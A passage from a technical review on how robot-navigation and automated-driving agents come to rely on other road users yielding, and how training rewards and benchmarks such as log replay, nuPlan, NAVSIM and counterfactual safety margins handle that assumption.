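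Branching also takes a lot of computation. With eight extra steps for each step of the main run, the simulator does nine times the work, so 20 million steps become 180 million. Strictly, the definition requires removing one person's reaction at a time. With 20 people, that takes 160 extra steps for each main step, or about 3.2 billion in all. Removing everyone's reactions at once takes far less computation, but if the copy ends at the first contact, the program doesn't identify who else was making way. Designers could reduce the work by branching only every few steps, or only when somebody is close enough to reach the robot within the window.

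#### A simpler charge for making people move

Nishimura and Yonetani also let people react and penalize the robot for it, but without copying anything. Their robot can beep, and simulated pedestrians ahead of it then move away. The robot loses points for each beep with somebody in range, and it loses more the closer that person is. This penalty applies whether or not a collision would have followed. The robot is penalized for driving at people silently only if it comes uncomfortably close.

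In a crowd of 20, the beeping robot reached its goal in 90.6% of tests, against 70.0% for an earlier method that only avoids people. The earlier method ran out of time in 11.6% of tests, and the beeping robot never did. But with 15 pedestrians, the beeping robot had more collisions, 11.8% against 6.4%. The two robots differed in what they could do as well as in their reward, so these figures don't show the effect of the penalty for beeping alone.

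### Learning to drive against replayed traffic

Training for automated cars often uses log replay, in which the other road users repeat their recorded paths whatever the agent does. In *DriveMLP*, Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) trained a small network this way on nuPlan, a collection of more than 1,500 hours of human driving in four cities.

Replay was chosen because of the reward, which had nothing to do with yielding. At each step, the agent gets more reward the closer it is to the position and speed of the human driver who made the recording. If other drivers reacted to the agent, the situation would change and the human's path would no longer be a sensible guide. An episode ends with a fixed penalty if the agent leaves the road, overlaps another road user or an obstacle, or strays too far from the human's path.

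On nuPlan's main test set, this agent had an overall driving score of 90.38 against replayed traffic and 86.51 against cars that follow a simple rule for reacting to the vehicle in front. The best earlier imitation-learning method scored 90.43 and 83.31. When Canevaro and colleagues trained the same network to copy human actions without letting it drive during training, it scored 53.64 and 32.36, so practice at driving made a large difference. It is unclear whether replaying the traffic mattered, because they did not train a version among reactive cars, and an overall driving score is not a collision rate.

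#### What a recording still contains

People in a replay do not react to the agent, but their recorded movements still include reactions to the driver who made the recording. Suppose the crossing encounter was recorded from the robot that drove on. In the replay, the pedestrian slows after one second whatever the agent does. An agent that copies the recorded robot exactly passes 0.74 m from her, incurs no penalty and earns the full reward, even though the counterfactual count is 1. An agent half a metre behind the recorded robot collides with her, coming within 0.41 m of her centre, because she does not adjust to the delay.

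Replay therefore penalises the agent for relying on people to react to what it does, and rewards it for relying on reactions that are already in the recording. Yadav and Meisen make a similar criticism of replay in merging, where an agent can wait for a gap it is bound to get and so never learns to negotiate for one.

They also compared kinds of training traffic directly, although their agent learned by imitation rather than reinforcement. One version trained with replayed traffic, one with road users whose reactions were generated by a learned model, and one with an even mix of the two. All three then drove in replayed traffic for six seconds at a time.

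| Training traffic | Collisions when replanning every 2 s | Every 1 s | Every 0.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed | 2.38% | 2.24% | 3.08% |
| Reactive | 2.24% | 2.10% | 3.35% |
| Half and half | 2.18% | 2.00% | 3.10% |

The differences are small next to the variation between runs, which was 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points in most cases and over 0.4 in one. Still, training among reactive road users did not clearly make the agent worse at handling traffic that ignores it. It had over 23% fewer collisions than the replay-trained agent in the first second, but more in the last two seconds. Yadav and Meisen suspect that their simulated road users become passive over several seconds, whereas recorded drivers stay assertive. If so, an agent trained only among simulated road users would get used to ones who yield too easily.

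*SimScale* (2025) also reports a small advantage for reactive traffic. Driving scores rose from 43.7 to 44.4 with one image-processing network and from 45.6 to 46.7 with another, even though the reactive training set was smaller. Neither comparison tests whether an agent has come to depend on others making way, which would require testing the same agent in both reactive and non-reactive traffic.

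The label "log replay" can also be misleading, because the recorded cars may still react to the agent. In *HAD-Gen* (2025), they switch to a car-following rule when the agent gets close, so they brake for it. An agent trained this way can learn to rely on other cars to brake.

### Forbidding reliance or putting a price on it

The reward example from the first section shows how differently these methods treat an agent that pushes through. The robot earns 10 points for reaching its goal and loses 20 for a collision. Suppose that everyone yields in the reactive simulations, and that branching reduces the robot's score by 1 point per encounter.

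| Training | Score for pushing through | If giving way costs 0.5 points | If giving way costs 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive people, collision penalty only | 10 | pushes through | pushes through |
| Invisible robot | −20 | gives way | gives way |
| Reactive people with branching | 9 | gives way | pushes through |

With an invisible robot, the length of the delay makes no difference, because pushing through always ends in a collision. With branching, the robot can still ask people to make way when waiting would take very long, such as when an endless stream of pedestrians is crossing in front of it. The intrusion cost also sets a finite penalty for this, but in a reactive crowd the penalty shrinks as people yield more. In replayed traffic, the result depends on who went first in the recording.

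However, the penalty can be set at the wrong level. A robot that accepts a 1-point penalty to save 3 points will also drive at a person looking at her phone. If a share p of real people fail to yield, pushing through scores 10 − 30p on average. A simulation in which everybody yields leaves out the 30p, and a penalty of 30p per counterfactual collision would put it back. A 1-point penalty is therefore right if one person in 30 doesn't yield, and too low if one in ten doesn't.

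Designers could get the same average without copying by making one simulated person in 30 ignore the robot. The robot would get some practice with people who keep coming, and might learn to recognise them in time to brake. But it would learn about the danger only from an occasional loss of 30 points, whereas branching gives it a small penalty in every dangerous encounter. Both methods require knowing p, which cannot be learned from a simulator.

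## How is the assumption built into evaluation?

Evaluators often have less data and less access to the agent's software than the engineers who trained it. A roadside camera supplies only positions and speeds. A driving log supplies everyone's complete path, but those paths are fixed, and usually only the developer can rerun the agent's software. Each kind of evidence allows a different version of the no-reaction assumption, and each version introduces its own errors.

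### Time to collision

Time to collision is the time left before two road users touch if both keep their present speed and direction. For one car following another, Yan, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of automated driving system safety metrics with logged vehicle trajectory data*, write it as

TTC = (x₁ − x₂ − d) / (v₂ − v₁)

where x₁ and v₁ are the position and speed of the car in front, x₂ and v₂ are those of the car behind, and d is the length of a car. The top line is the gap between the bumpers and the bottom line is the closing speed. If the car behind is no faster than the one in front, there is no time to collision.

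Suppose an automated car travelling at 10 m/s moves into a lane 10 m in front of a driver going 15 m/s. The driver takes one second to react and then brakes at 5 m/s², while the automated car holds its speed.

| Time since the merge | Gap | Closing speed | Time to collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 10.0 m | 5.0 m/s | 2.0 s |
| 0.5 s | 7.5 m | 5.0 m/s | 1.5 s |
| 1.0 s | 5.0 m | 5.0 m/s | 1.0 s |
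| 1.5 s | 3.1 m | 2.5 m/s | 1.25 s |
| 2.0 s | 2.5 m | 0 m/s | none |

Between 1.0 and 1.5 seconds, the cars get closer but the time to collision goes up, because the formula now uses the braking driver's reduced speed, which reflects his reaction. An evaluator who wants to exclude that reaction can use the lowest value, which in this case occurs just as he starts to brake. How hard he then has to brake is a separate measure.

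Time to collision also needs a threshold. A driver gaining on a slow lorry 300 m ahead would eventually hit it if he did nothing, but nobody would call that dangerous. Yan and colleagues mention a 1.5-second threshold from earlier work and use one second in part of their own. Our merge is dangerous by the 1.5-second threshold but narrowly avoids being so by the one-second threshold.

The formula covers only the car directly ahead, so it can miss a car cutting in from the next lane. Yan and colleagues compared it with two measures that make different assumptions. The PEGASUS research project's Criticality Metric assumes that other vehicles keep their speed and heading but lets the tested car take evasive action. A metric from the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, assumes that one other vehicle does the worst thing it can and that the tested car responds as well as possible.

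The worst-case metric, the PEGASUS metric and time to collision were tested on 5,050 simulated motorway drives, 50 of which ended in a crash. The worst-case metric caught the largest share of the moments at which a crash had become unavoidable, but it also raised alarms when one car was merely overtaking another. The PEGASUS metric generally caught more of these moments than time to collision did, and a similar share of its alarms were correct.

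However, this test treats every alarm on a drive without a crash as a false alarm, because the researchers could find no objective definition of a near miss. That standard may be reasonable for a warning system, but it is wrong for our purposes because it would penalize a measure for flagging the merge above, where only the other driver's braking prevented a crash.

### Post-encroachment time

Post-encroachment time is the time between the first road user leaving the place where two paths cross and the second one arriving there. It is calculated from the paths people actually took, so there is no need to guess them.

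If we treat the robot and the pedestrian from the crossing encounter as points, the robot passes the crossing point at 3.0 seconds and she reaches it at 4.1 seconds, so the post-encroachment time is 1.1 seconds. If she had slowed to 0.7 m/s instead of 0.9 m/s, it would have been 2.0 seconds. It is also 2.0 seconds in the case where the robot halved its speed and she kept walking. The counterfactual collision count is 1 if she slows to 0.7 m/s, because she made all the room, and 0 if the robot halves its speed, because the robot made all the room.

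Post-encroachment time is a good measure of how narrow a miss was and requires no reference path. But a robot can get a value that looks safe by making other people wait.

### Log replay and pose divergence

With a recording of a whole scene, an evaluator can put a different driver into it. Log replay works as follows:

1. The program loads the recorded position of every road user at every moment and places the agent where the recorded vehicle started.
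2. The agent's policy receives the scene and chooses an action.
3. The program moves the agent accordingly, and moves everyone else to their next recorded position.
4. It checks whether the agent overlaps anyone.
5. It returns to step 2 until the recording ends.

In step 3, the others do not react to the agent. This is not a problem while the agent drives exactly like the recorded vehicle. Once it drives differently, there is pose divergence, which *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (White and Anguelov, 2023) defines as the difference between the vehicle's logged and simulated behaviour in position, heading, speed or acceleration.

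Suppose the recorded vehicle drove at 15 m/s and another car followed 20 m behind at the same speed. In the simulation, the agent takes the recorded vehicle's place but drives at 12 m/s. The gap shrinks by 3 m each second, so the following car hits the agent after 6.7 seconds. The following driver may have been attentive. He kept his speed because the car in front kept its speed, and the simulation replays his recorded motion even though the car in front is now slower.

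By the definition used so far, this counts as a counterfactual collision, since a driver who did not respond to the agent would have hit it. But almost any driver would brake for a car 20 m ahead that is 3 m/s slower. White and Anguelov write that replayed road users "heavily overestimate the aggressiveness of real actors", because nothing makes them leave their planned route.

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ReactSim-Bench*, measured how often a large divergence from the recorded drive can lead to a collision. They assembled 2,636 scenes in which an automated car turns a different way from the recorded car, takes a different line or drives at a different speed. When they replayed the other traffic unchanged, the automated car was in at least one collision in 83.46% of scenes. This rate is far higher than an ordinary set of drives would produce, because they kept only scenes that would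 force somebody to react.

Six learned models of traffic then controlled the other vehicles. Under replay, there were 0.98 collisions per scene in which the other vehicle was at fault, compared with 0.14 under the best model. So a plausible driver could have avoided most of the collisions under replay. The rate was only 0.01 when the same model also controlled the automated car and could make both sides avoid each other. Simulated drivers that look competent in that easier test can still fail to react to an unfamiliar agent, so a collision may be the simulated driver's failure rather than the agent's.

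### nuPlan's two scores

Replay is still used partly because it takes little compute and requires no model of how people drive. In *MixSim* (2023), Suo wrote that the self-driving industry largely relied on replay. Public benchmarks now often report results with and without it.

nuPlan, the collection of human driving on which Canevaro and colleagues trained their agent, comes with a simulator that has two modes. In the non-reactive mode everyone repeats the recording. In the reactive mode, other cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a rule that sets a car's acceleration from its own speed, the gap to the vehicle ahead and the closing speed. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), nuPlan's own description, explains that reacting cars reduce false collisions and let scenes run for longer. Pedestrians and cyclists do not react in either mode, because the designers considered their behaviour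 "often uncooperative and thus hard to model". Even a reactive nuPlan score therefore assumes that nobody on foot will step aside.

*Mosaic* (2026) reports that each scene gets a score from 0 to 100. A serious violation, such as a collision that is the agent's fault, reduces the scene's score to zero. Otherwise, the score is a weighted average of progress, time to collision, comfort and similar measures.

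The two modes can rank agents differently. *MDG* (2025) gives these scores for four planners, the programs that decide where a car drives, on a standard set of nuPlan scenes:

| Planner | Replayed traffic | Reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|
| IDM (the car-following rule itself) | 75.60 | 77.33 |
| GameFormer (learned) | 79.94 | 79.78 |
| PlanTF (learned by imitation) | 84.27 | 76.95 |
| PDM-Closed (rule-based) | 92.84 | 92.12 |

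PlanTF ranks second when nobody reacts and last when other cars do. *CaRL* (2025) reports a similar drop for Diffusion Planner, another planner trained by imitation, which scored 90 without reactions and 83 with them. A planner trained by reinforcement learning scored 91.3 without reactions and 90.6 with them.

These falls are the opposite of what we might expect, since an agent that relied on people making way should do worse when they can't. *CaRL* attributes them to imitation planners having learned from recordings, which makes replayed traffic what they are used to. Replay probably also favors an agent that drives much like the recorded human, because it stays close to the recorded positions, where the traffic has already made room for a car.

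The reactive cars also react to less than their name suggests. Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025) point out in *nuPlan-R* that cars controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model respond only to the vehicle ahead and keep to the centre of their lane, so at a junction they may drive straight into the agent's path. They ran Diffusion Planner in several kinds of traffic for eight seconds at a time. Its collision rate was 2.33% with these rule-based cars, higher than the 1.53% with replayed traffic, which cannot react at all. With simulated drivers that had learned from data, the rate was 1.45%.

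Peng and colleagues also scored the recorded human drivers by replaying their cars while the traffic around them reacted. On a random selection of scenes, the humans scored 75.86 among the rule-based cars and 94.25 among the learned ones. The lower score probably understates how well the humans drove. A replayed car cannot respond when a simulated car brakes earlier than the original did, so pose divergence causes collisions here too, but this time because the other cars have left their recorded positions.

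The choice of reactive traffic also affected rankings. In a harder set of scenes, PlanTF ranked fifth of eight planners when the surrounding cars followed rules and second when a learned model drove them. Peng and colleagues regard the second ranking as fairer. Their simulated traffic is closer to real traffic on several measures, but it was trained on recorded driving, as were the planners that gained most, and this similarity may have helped those planners. In *nuPlan-R*, only the vehicles most likely to interact with the agent react, while the others still repeat their recorded paths.

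The difference between an agent's two nuPlan scores therefore reflects how closely the agent imitates the recorded driver and how badly the simulated cars behave, as well as how much the agent depends on people yielding. To measure that dependence alone, an evaluator would have to keep the same traffic model in both tests and switch off only its response to the agent.

### NAVSIM and its successors

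NAVSIM is a newer benchmark for systems that drive from camera images. A recording doesn't show what the agent would have seen from a different position, so in the first version the agent plans only once. The program then carries out that plan for four seconds while everyone else follows the recording (Dauner, 2024). *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) argues that this is best viewed as an open-loop test, in which the agent never has to deal with the results of its own actions.

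The short horizon of four seconds limits pose divergence. The agent that drove 3 m/s too slowly was hit after 6.7 seconds, so it would pass. To be hit within four seconds, it would have to average 5 m/s less than the recorded vehicle. But four seconds is too short to show how a slowly developing conflict ends.

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) gives the formula for the first version's score:

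score = NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 2·C + 5·EP) / 12

NC is 1 if the agent causes no collision, and DAC is 1 if it stays on the drivable area. TTC, C and EP stand for time to collision, comfort and progress. The time-to-collision check adds a second no-reaction assumption. According to *MORE* (2026), it extrapolates motion at constant speed and heading, so a plan can fail it without touching anyone's recorded path. A plan that fails only this check scores 7/12, or about 58%, while one that causes a collision scores 0.

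NC excludes collisions for which the agent is not responsible. This removes many of the false collisions that replay creates, such as the one with the following car that had no reason to brake, but it may also remove collisions that matter. If the fault rule always assigns fault to the car behind, then an agent that merges 10 m in front of a faster driver is not penalized under NC when the replayed driver runs into it, even though the agent clearly relied on that driver to brake. The time-to-collision check could still catch this if it covers traffic behind the agent as well as ahead.

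NAVSIM v2 adds a second stage, in which the agent plans again from artificial images of positions it might have reached. *FPD-Drive* (2026) says that the surrounding traffic in this stage responds to the agent's planned behaviour, but *DriveVLA-M0* (2026) describes the follow-up scenes as computed in advance, which must limit how closely the traffic can respond. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports a strong correlation between the two-stage score and nuPlan's closed-loop score. This is useful evidence that the two-stage test can replace nuPlan's, which needs more computation, but any faults in nuPlan's simulated drivers also affect the comparison.

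Results labeled "v2" can still come from tests in which the surrounding traffic does not react. *DriveVLA-M0*, for example, also reports results that use the newer scoring formula on the older set of scenes, with non-reactive traffic. The newer formula also does not penalize a violation that the recorded human driver committed too. If this exemption covers the time-to-collision check, an agent can cut in as sharply as the human did, and rely just as much on the driver behind, without losing points.

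Researchers disagree about which benchmarks are reactive. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* says that Bench2Drive, a test in a synthetic city, has reactive traffic, but Peng and colleagues list it as non-reactive. Readers learn little from the word "reactive" unless the author also says who reacts, to what and by which rule.

### Waymo's simulated takeovers

Waymo needed simulation in 2019 for a different reason. Most of its cars had trained operators who could take over, and after a takeover nobody could observe what the software would have done next. Schwall and colleagues explain how the company used simulation to estimate this.

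Engineers first did an ordinary log replay. They ran the software version the car had been using, starting from the car's position and speed at the takeover, and fed it the recorded sensor data. They then compared the simulated car's path with the recorded paths of everyone nearby. If the simulated car overlapped nobody, they recorded no contact.

If it did overlap somebody, as in the crosswalk example from the first section, they replaced that person's recorded path with one from a model of human collision avoidance, because the recorded path was a response to the operator's driving and not to the software's. In the model, the driver notices that something unexpected is happening, takes some time to respond, and then brakes or swerves as hard as a person can. Schwall and colleagues say that Waymo calibrated these models on real collisions and near-collisions, with separate versions for heavy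 trucks, pedestrians and cyclists.

More than 99.9% of takeovers led to no simulated contact, but the simulated contacts included five of the eight most severe events in the report. Waymo would have missed all five if it had counted only what happened on the road.

In one of those five, another car was driving the wrong way in the Waymo car's lane late at night. Although the method was designed to avoid assuming that other drivers do not react, Waymo made that assumption here because this driver's behaviour suggested that he was impaired or very tired. In the simulation, the Waymo car stopped in its lane and the other car hit it at 29 mph.

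Each model produced a single response per situation, so an encounter counted as either contact or no contact. In our merge, a driver who brakes at 5 m/s² has to start within 1.5 seconds to avoid contact. A model with a response time of one second would therefore produce no contact. If one real driver in ten took longer than 1.5 seconds, one such merge in ten would end in a crash, and the method would count none of them. Waymo acknowledged that it could have calculated probabilities instead, but considered this more complex.

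These results describe software from 2019, and the method doesn't work for cars with nobody behind the wheel, because there are no takeovers to simulate. *A Counterfactual Safety Margin Perspective on the Scoring of Autonomous Vehicles’ Riskiness* (Zanardi, Censi and colleagues, 2023) cites a later Waymo report that lists 2 major and 18 minor contacts over a million miles without a driver. It also cites studies in which Waymo put its software into reconstructions of fatal crashes and compared it with a model of an unimpaired human who always watches the road.

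Waymo also runs a public research contest for simulated road users. Its *sim agents* rules, which now use metrics from 2025, require entrants to submit 32 different eight-second continuations of each scene. This would allow a range of human responses instead of one, but the contest is about realistic traffic and doesn't show how Waymo now counts contacts in its own safety work.

### Replacing another driver's behaviour

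Waymo tried to predict what the other driver would probably have done. Hart and Knoll's counterfactual policy evaluation instead tests the agent, before it is allowed to act, against several things the driver might do.

Each copy of the traffic replaces one of the K nearest vehicles with a vehicle that follows one of M behaviours, giving K × M copies. The copies in which the replaced vehicle holds its speed are closest to plain non-reaction. In others it brakes or accelerates at 2 m/s², which adds drivers who make things worse, perhaps by accident. These copies reveal an agent that copes only while everyone carries on as before. The remaining vehicles still react, so a replaced car that brakes can affect the agent through a third car.

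The learned policy Hart and Knoll tested reached its goal in only 32% of episodes and collided in 48% when used by itself. They then let it drive only when it had no collision in any copy, and otherwise handed control to the simpler lane-following program. With this rule, the policy drove 76% of the time, almost every episode reached the goal, and there were no collisions in 250 episodes. With that many episodes, the true collision rate could still be around 1%.

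The gain comes from the combination of the two programs, so it doesn't show that the check would improve a policy that was already good. The gain also depends on the strict threshold. The program averages over all copies, so with four neighbouring vehicles and three behaviours, one collision in twelve copies gives a rate of 8.3%. A 10% threshold would let the agent proceed even if it was certain to crash whenever one particular driver failed to brake.

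### How much misbehaviour an agent can tolerate

Testing an agent against a pool of behaviours shows whether it copes with each one. Zanardi and colleagues instead ask how bad the behaviour has to become before there is a collision. The team, which includes researchers at the reinsurance company Swiss Re, designed the method so that insurers and regulators could use it too.

They start from a recorded episode and choose a type of misbehaviour whose intensity λ they can raise from zero. At each intensity they simulate the episode, several times if chance is involved. The counterfactual safety margin is

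λ* = the smallest λ for which P(collision) > ε

where ε is a small probability that stops a rare fluke from deciding the result. A large margin means that others can misbehave badly before anyone gets hurt.

Zanardi and colleagues use five types:

| Misbehaviour | What the intensity changes |
|---|---|
| Aggressiveness | a setting in the other drivers' car-following rule |
| Distraction | how long drivers look away, up to 5 s at a time |
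| Illegal precedence | the probability of ignoring a stop sign or red light |
| Impaired reflexes | a delay of up to 1 s in what drivers perceive |
| Unseen | how close the automated car must be before others see it |

The "unseen" type makes non-reaction one end of an intensity scale. At zero intensity, other drivers see the automated car normally, and at the highest they see it only from 5 cm away, so in practice they never react to it.

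The margin distinguishes merges that get the same counterfactual collision count. Our merge left a gap of 10 m, and another might leave 20 m at the same speeds. If the driver behind never reacts, both end in a collision, so both count 1. To avoid a collision by braking at 5 m/s², he must start within 1.5 seconds of the first merge or 3.5 seconds of the second. A normal response takes one second, so he could be 0.5 seconds slower than usual after the first merge and 2.5 seconds slower after the second.

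However, the result depends on the type of misbehaviour. In both merges he needs 5 m to respond and 2.5 m to brake, so he must see the automated car from at least 7.5 m away. The "unseen" margin is therefore the same, even though the second merge gives him much more time.

To run the simulation properly, an evaluator needs the agent's software, since the agent may respond to the misbehaviour. Companies may not want to share it, so Zanardi and colleagues calculate a lower and an upper limit on the margin. For the lower limit, the automated car repeats its recorded path r whatever happens. For the upper limit, a program searches for the emergency manoeuvre that would cause the least severe injuries, which is the best possible r*. The true margin should lie between the two limits, provided the real software does at least as well as repeating the recorded path.

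In tests on simulated scenes, the probability of collision rose on average with the disturbance's intensity, although in some single episodes a very large disturbance prevented a collision that a smaller one would have caused. Deliberately impairing a driving program, by delaying its observations by 0.2 seconds or limiting its view to 10 m, generally reduced its margin, as it should. This shows that the margin can detect large, known faults in the same program. The tests don't show whether it would correctly rank two companies' cars, which is a harder question.

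The margin also depends on where a car drives. A car among careful drivers on wide roads will record fewer dangerous episodes than an equally good one in a crowded city centre. Zanardi and colleagues intend this, because an insurer has to cover the combination of car and place. But anyone comparing two agents would have to test them in the same scenes.

The five scales cannot simply be added up either, because there is no natural way to weigh half a second of delay against a one-in-five chance of running a red light. Zanardi and colleagues suggest weighting each misbehaviour by how often people commit it, and they expect the frequencies to come from insurance claims and recordings from automated cars.

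## What do these scores show that actual collision counts hide?

A test in which nobody reacts introduces its own errors, so it is worth running only if it reveals something about an agent that its actual collisions don't. The clearest evidence that it can comes from Yao and colleagues, who trained some robots in a crowd that avoided them and others in a crowd that did not, then tested every robot in both crowds.

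### The same robots in two crowds

Each crowd had 20 simulated people in a 12 m square. For each kind of crowd, Yao and colleagues trained three robots that differed only in their training seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices. They tested every robot in every kind of crowd, using 250 test cases for each of five test seeds, so each rate below comes from 3,750 runs.

| Trained among | Collisions among reactive people | Collisions among non-reactive people |
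|---|---|---|
| Reactive people | 0.93% | 49.52% |
| Non-reactive people | 0.08% | 2.93% |

In both kinds of crowd, the robots trained among reactive people collided more often than those trained among non-reactive people. When the crowd was non-reactive, they collided about 17 times as often. But if we had tested each group only in the kind of crowd it trained in, the robots trained among reactive people would have seemed safer, with a collision rate of 0.93% compared with 2.93% for the other group.

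Testing both groups among reactive people ranks them correctly but shows little about how large the difference is. The first group's collision rate was 0.93%, or about 35 collisions in 3,750 runs, and the second group's was 0.08%, or 3 collisions. Both groups reached their goals in more than 99% of runs. The first group's rate also had a standard deviation of 0.76 percentage points between training seeds, nearly as large as the gap between the groups.

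A collision happens only if the robot gets onto a collision course that it does not resolve itself and the other person does not resolve it either. If the first happens in a share c of runs, and the second in a share p of those, the collision rate is c × p. Among reactive people p is close to zero, so the rate is low whatever c is, and the 0.93% could not show that c was high. When people do not react, p is 1 and the collision rate is c, which was about a half for the robots trained among reactive people.

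A few inattentive people would expose the difference. If the whole crowd ignored the robot in one run out of 50, the first group's collision rate would rise from 0.93% to about 1.9%, and the second group's from 0.08% to about 0.14%. These estimates are rough, because real crowds mix attentive and inattentive people, and the cross-test included no mixed crowds.

Both groups also trained with the intrusion cost and its limit, so penalizing a robot for entering people's predicted paths did not stop it from relying on them to yield if they had yielded throughout training. This fits the earlier calculation, in which the cost disappeared as the pedestrian made more effort, although Yao and colleagues do not report how often these robots intruded.

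#### How far the result reaches

Some of the 49.52% may come from unfamiliarity, because learned policies often do worse in any crowd that differs from the one they trained in. Yao and colleagues tested the robots trained among non-reactive people in other unfamiliar crowds. The collision rate rose from 2.93% to 5.71% when people walked in tight groups, and to 12.75% when a fifth of them could move at up to 2 m/s. These increases were much smaller than the one for robots trained among reactive people when the people around them stopped reacting. A crowd that avoided them was also unfamiliar to the robots trained among non-reactive people, yet they collided less in it than before. Unfamiliarity is therefore unlikely to explain most of the difference, though nobody has measured its share.

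The cross-test covers one training method in one simulator. Santjoko and colleagues earlier found much the same pattern with a different method, but also with simulated people. Yao and colleagues also drove a real robot among people on an outdoor terrace, but did not compare the two kinds of training there.

The test crowd is also extreme because nobody in it reacts, so the 49.52% figure doesn't predict what would happen on a real pavement. It also may not match how often these robots needed people's help to avoid collisions when the people around them did react.

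### Careful planners can depend on others too

A robot can depend on the people around it to avoid collisions even if it does not push ahead. The rule-based planner ORCA, for example, looks cautious as long as everyone cooperates. *Crowd-Robot Interaction* compares ORCA with four learned policies over 500 test cases in each setting.

| Planner | Collisions among reactive people | Collisions among non-reactive people |
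|---|---|---|
| ORCA | 0% | 57% |
| CADRL (learned) | 3% | 22% |
| LSTM-RL (learned) | 2% | 3% |
| SARL (learned) | 1% | 0% |
| LM-SARL (learned) | 0% | 0% |

When people reacted to the planners, ORCA tied with LM-SARL for first place. It took the longest to reach its goal, averaging 12.29 seconds against 10.59 for LM-SARL, and never came within 0.2 m of anyone. An evaluator looking at collisions, speed and personal space would have called it the most considerate of the five planners. But it came last by a wide margin when people stopped helping to avoid collisions.

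ORCA's zero is weak evidence of its skill. Chen and colleagues mark it as a result of the design. The simulated people also run ORCA, so they behaved exactly as the planner assumed. Chen and colleagues also gave ORCA an extra 0.1 m of clearance to make the comparison with the learned policies fair.

CADRL's collision rate rose from 3% to 22% for a different reason. It considers the robot's encounter with one person at a time, which Chen and colleagues blame for its collisions. So a high collision rate among non-reactive people can mean that a robot has learned to push through, was designed to expect help, or anticipates badly. Actual collision counts hide all three faults when people make way.

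The other three learned policies did well in both settings, but this does not contradict the cross-test. Chen and colleagues used a different reward in each setting, which suggests that they trained the policies separately for each one. If so, the table shows that a learned policy can do well among people who don't yield if it trained among such people, but not how a policy trained among people who yield would do there. Even with no collisions in 500 cases, a policy's true collision rate could be about 0.6%.

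### More events from fewer encounters

Removing other people's reactions also produces more collisions to count. A robot that Yao and colleagues trained among reactive people would need about 1,075 runs in that crowd to produce ten collisions, but only about 20 among non-reactive people.

On a real pavement, counterfactual scoring could reduce the number of encounters needed to compare two robots by far more. Suppose two delivery robots have 2,000 encounters each. In 2% of robot A's encounters and 1% of robot B's, only the pedestrian's reaction can prevent contact, and one such reaction in 1,000 fails. We would expect 40 counterfactual collisions for A and 20 for B. The difference between two such counts has a standard deviation of about √(40 + 20), or 7.7, so a gap of 20 is unlikely to be due to chance. The expected numbers of actual collisions are only 0.04 and 0.02, so both robots would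 almost certainly have none. Each robot would need two million encounters before we could expect 40 actual collisions from A and 20 from B.

This only works if the two robots' conflicts are equally dangerous. Suppose A approaches slowly and in plain view, so that one reaction in 2,000 fails, while B comes round corners fast and one in 500 fails. Although B has half as many conflicts as A, it then has twice as many collisions. Comparing conflicts would lead us to choose B wrongly, and the larger sample would make us confident in that choice.

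### How well conflicts predict crashes

Traffic researchers face the same difficulty. They usually check a conflict measure by using regression to compare it with the number of accidents at the same places, but *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) points out that the ratio of accidents to conflicts is hard to keep stable. A ratio from one junction may not hold at another, and there is even less reason to expect a ratio from human drivers to hold for robots.

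In 2006, Songchitruksa and Tarko proposed a different approach, based on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that estimates how often something more extreme than anything yet observed will happen. Hydrologists can use it to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. *Advances and Applications of Computer Vision Techniques in Vehicle Trajectory Generation* (2023) explains that the method is attractive in traffic research because it lets researchers estimate long-term crash frequency from conflicts observed over a short period.

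*Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) applies one version to time to collision. Researchers choose a threshold u and keep every encounter whose lowest time to collision falls below it. They fit a curve, called the generalised Pareto distribution, to the amounts by which these encounters fall below the threshold. A crash is an encounter that falls all the way to zero, so they extend the curve to that point:

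P(crash, given a conflict) = (1 + ξu/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets how quickly conflicts become rarer as they get closer to a crash, and ξ sets the shape of the curve. In the simplest case, ξ is zero and the formula becomes e^(−u/σ), where σ is the average amount by which conflicts fall below the threshold.

Suppose u is 1.5 seconds and conflicts fall below it by 0.20 seconds on average. The formula gives one crash in about 1,800 conflicts. If the average is 0.25 seconds, it gives one in about 400. A roadside camera could easily be off by 0.05 seconds, and that error changes the estimate more than fourfold.

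*Improving Crash Frequency Prediction* cites studies in which this approach predicted crash frequencies more accurately than regression. That is a modest achievement, given Laureshyn and Várhelyi's warning about such estimates. Researchers have nevertheless begun to use the approach with sensor data from automated cars. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) describes how Anis and colleagues used such data to estimate crash risk on six road networks in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles.

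The observed times to collision used to score an agent already include other people's reactions. In the earlier merge, the driver behind braked after one second and the time to collision fell to 1.0 seconds. If he had braked after half a second, it would have fallen only to 1.5 seconds, even though the automated car behaved identically. An agent among alert drivers therefore gets a lower estimated crash risk, just as it gets a lower actual collision count.

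The approach also assumes that crashes are the far end of the same spectrum as conflicts, as *A Unified Probabilistic Approach to Traffic Conflict Detection* states. This is plausible when crashes happen because people react a little too late, but less so when someone never saw the agent. A counterfactual collision cost is meant to account for the person who doesn't react, and observing a thousand pedestrians who slowed in time reveals little about one who was reading a message.

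### Simulators that learn from safe endings

Collisions that people prevent are also missing from the recordings that developers use to build simulators. Some newer simulators are world models, programs that generate a video of what would happen next from a camera image and a planned path. They learn mostly from ordinary driving, in which even dangerous moments nearly always end safely because somebody brakes or swerves. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tests how this affects their predictions. Survivorship bias is the error of drawing conclusions only from the cases that survived.

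The researchers took 100 dashcam recordings of real accidents involving the car with the camera. They gave each model a single image from about 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 or 0.5 seconds before impact and the path that the car actually took. The model had to predict how everyone else would move. People then watched the generated videos and noted whether each showed a collision, which was always the correct outcome.

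Half a second before impact, a model called Vista generated a collision in 9% of scenes and one called GEM in 12%. Little else can happen in that time, so the difficulty of predicting the distant future cannot explain these figures.

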